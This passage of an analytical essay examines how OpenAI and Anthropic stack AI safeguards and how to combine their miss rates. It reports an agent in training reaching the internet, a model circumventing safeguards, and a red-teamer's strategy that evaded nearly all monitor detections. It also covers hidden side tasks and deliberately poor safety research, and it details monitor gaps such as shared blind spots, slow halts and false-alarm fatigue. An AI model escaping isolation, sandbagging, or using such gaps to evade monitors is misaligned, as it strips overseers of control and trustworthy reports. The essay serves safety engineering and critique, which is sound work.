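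Anthropic relies on such an argument when it reasons that a model willing to attack would probably do so several times. If the model decided at random whether to attack at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack would be at most about 37%, whatever its rate of attack. Anthropic therefore thinks that, for several kinds of harm, catching even a low share of attempts would be enough, because people would then look for similar attempts and reverse the damage.

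The argument is weaker if attempts by the same model resemble one another, as they are likely to. A monitor that catches one attempt in five on average may always catch a fifth of the kinds of attack and never catch the rest. If all ten attempts are of the same kind, the chance of an alarm is 20%, rather than the 89% it would be if detections were independent. Anthropic gives reasons to think that a model's decisions to attack are roughly independent, but the argument also depends on detections being roughly independent.

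Stopping a model also takes time. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and people began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before they stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A central control system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

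The episode supports layering, since monitoring caught what isolation had let through. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. An agent in one of the recorded intrusions issued a command every 10.5 seconds. At that pace, one agent would issue about 100 commands in 18 minutes and three in 35 seconds, and ten thousand agents would issue about 33,000 in 35 seconds.

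False alarms also limit how often an operator can halt everything. One of Anthropic's monitors flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, and people read about 50 records a week. At those rates, 100,000 ordinary exchanges would produce 1,000 flags and leave 50 for human review. The operator can't stop all work for every flag and has to wait for a more convincing one, which helps a patient attacker.

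### Changing the stack

After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI suspended access to it, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access.

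An AI operator can retrain the model it is defending against, which few other defenders can do, and this may be its greatest advantage. But the replay tested the new stack only on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. It shows that the new stack is better at catching those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about misbehavior that the old stack never revealed. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehavior, so a run with no alerts may mean only that the model didn't try to misbehave.

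A change can also weaken a stack without anyone noticing. Anthropic regularly updates its second-stage monitoring filters without measuring how many real attacks the new version would discard. Its published detection rates may therefore describe a stack no longer in use.

### How developers credit several safeguards

The first premise, that people multiply the strengths of their monitors, is only partly true of developers' public documents. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI claims that when one layer fails, the others can prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene. This is more modest than the multiplication claim, and the September episode is an example of layers working this way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which covers the same document, adds that OpenAI no longer considers isolation enough to contain highly capable models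 and now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

Counting OpenAI's four layers would still be misleading, because the company relies on them to different degrees at different stages. A claim about the stack therefore has to specify the stage. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for real work, the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, on classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, and on monitoring.

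Anthropic's risk report divides the problem in two. For a model to cause harm, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed, so:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

This formula always holds if the second probability is for models that would make the attempt. For each of six routes to harm, Anthropic grades every mitigating factor as weak or moderate instead of putting numbers into the formula. For example, one route is a model planting flaws in code that a later model could exploit. Anthropic grades the model's likely lack of any such goal, the monitoring, and the other security measures each as moderate.

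Anthropic grades none of the factors in its summary above moderate, yet it judges the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". That judgment must therefore depend largely on how the factors combine, which the grades alone don't show. For example, if a moderate safeguard lets through one case in five, three independent ones together let through 0.8%. If half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, the three together let through about 10%.

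There are at least two possible common causes. One is the model's ability to hide what it is doing. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview is bad at this, and uses that belief to argue both that its audits would have revealed harmful goals and that its monitors would catch an attempt. If the model is better at hiding than the tests showed, both arguments are weaker. In one test, the model completed 3.8% of secret side tasks undetected when reasoning at length, which is still low but up from about zero for earlier models.

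The other possible cause is the monitors' common origin. An older Claude model, Opus 4.6, reviews internal activity and also checks proposed code changes. Anthropic staff spent tens of hours reading records by hand and found no sign that Claude models deliberately cover for one another. But monitors can share a blind spot without cooperating. Reading by hand can also reveal shared blind spots, since a person may notice something that every Claude model overlooks, and the staff found few important misses.

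In Anthropic's tests, too, the best attack did far better than the average one. The current version of one monitor caught more than 85% of attacks on most of the test sets. But a tester from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic treats the known gaps as roughly a fixed reduction in the monitor's detection rate, which is fair only as long as nothing searches for those gaps.

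Some layers increase the share of attacks missed. The second stage of Anthropic's monitoring receives only what the first stage flags, so an attack must be flagged by both to reach a person. If the first catches 90% of attacks and the second keeps 80% of those, people see 72%. The pair misses 28%, more than either stage would alone. If the two monitors were independent and either could raise an alarm, their miss rates would multiply and they would miss only 2%. In Anthropic's test of the second stage, it forwarded four of five planted attacks. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The second stage is there to reduce false alarms, so it would be a mistake to count it as another barrier.

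Anthropic is open about many of these limits. It reports errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and says that its standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". This makes its report much easier to assess than one with a single impressive number, but the report still lacks a rule for combining the grades.

### What a sound claim would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs a way to combine them.

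Suppose a developer wants the chance of a serious breach over some period to be at most R. Let J be the joint miss rate that the developer measures on the complete stack, B an allowance for shared blind spots that the test attacks don't cover, and N the largest number of attempts in the period. If no attempt has a better chance than J + B, the expected number of breaches is at most N × (J + B), and the chance of at least one can't be higher than that. The developer therefore needs:

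N × (J + B) ≤ R

The condition requires a limit on how much an attacker learns, because an attacker who improves may eventually have a better chance than J + B. The test attackers should therefore get as many tries and as much feedback as a real attacker could. The condition doesn't require independence between layers or between attempts.

Suppose the stack stops 3,000 test attacks in a row. The developer can then be 95% confident that J is below 0.1%, at least for attacks like those in the test. If B, the allowance for blind spots, is also 0.1% and R is 5%, the stack can face at most 25 attempts. Without B, the limit would be 50. To allow 1,000 attempts, J + B would have to be no more than 0.005%. Even if B were zero, showing this would take about 60,000 test attacks without a miss.

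The allowance B is the hardest part to justify because, by definition, the tests don't measure it. Reliability engineers can base a beta factor on past breakdowns, but developers have few recorded cases in which a whole stack of AI safeguards failed. They can still look for attacks that every layer missed and check how many layers depend on the same model, data or assumption. If nobody can justify a small value for B, developers should reduce N or add a different kind of layer.

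Some of the necessary testing has started. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. The company's monitoring also begins with probes that read a model's internal activity, which is different evidence from the text that a language model reviews. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings would be most useful here if they recorded which layers missed each attack as well as how each layer scored.

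A developer who rates safeguards with words like "moderate" still has to decide whether three moderate safeguards are good enough, and that decision depends on J and B. A skeptic could object that numbers for J and B would be mostly guesswork and that words are more honest, but writing down a range for each would let outsiders see which guess matters most.

### Whether another layer is the right investment

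OscarD extends the case against weak layers to AI safety, where the adversary may be a superhuman AI or a powerful state. OscarD adds that more layers make the whole defense harder to think about, which makes a mistake in the safety case more likely, and that the layers may interfere with one another. Anthropic reports a small example of interference. Its first-stage monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it focuses on other risks.

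To show that a superintelligent AI is aligned, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument that people can check step by step to many vaguer ones. OscarD also suggests there is a psychological danger that researchers will build lots of small defenses because the main problem of aligning such an AI seems too hard.

One reader, Chris Leong, replied that it would be odd to call something "defense in depth" if a few layers provided most of the protection. This is partly a point about words, but the label can also mislead people, since a stack with one real barrier and nine weak ones can look like ten barriers. Another reader, niplav, questioned the common picture of layers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up, but then withdrew the argument as confused. The argument was that real plans can vary in far more ways than a path through cheese, so blocking them all might take many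 more slices. The safety engineer's reply that even good barriers need backups also applies to OscarD's single strong argument. OscarD concedes that such arguments are rare and can contain unforeseen flaws.

The example of the three monitors shows when OscarD is right. A developer with money for one improvement could buy a fourth similar monitor and stop five more attacks in 10,000, or halve the blind spot and stop 100 more. Better alignment would also help, by making the model attempt fewer attacks. If attempts fell from 1,000 to ten, the stack could have a joint miss rate 100 times as high and still meet the same limit on risk.

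OscarD accepts that layers remain useful if they fail less often together, even when each has only a small chance of stopping an attack, and thinks the main reasonable plan is probably to have weaker AIs help solve the alignment problem. Those AIs need safeguards while they work. One of the six routes to harm that Anthropic examines covers this situation: a model deliberately does safety research badly. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak against this risk because deliberately bad work can look like ordinary mistakes and a model may not need to reason about it in words. It puts more trust in researchers checking the results themselves, so for this risk, paying for more of those checks looks like a better investment than another monitor.
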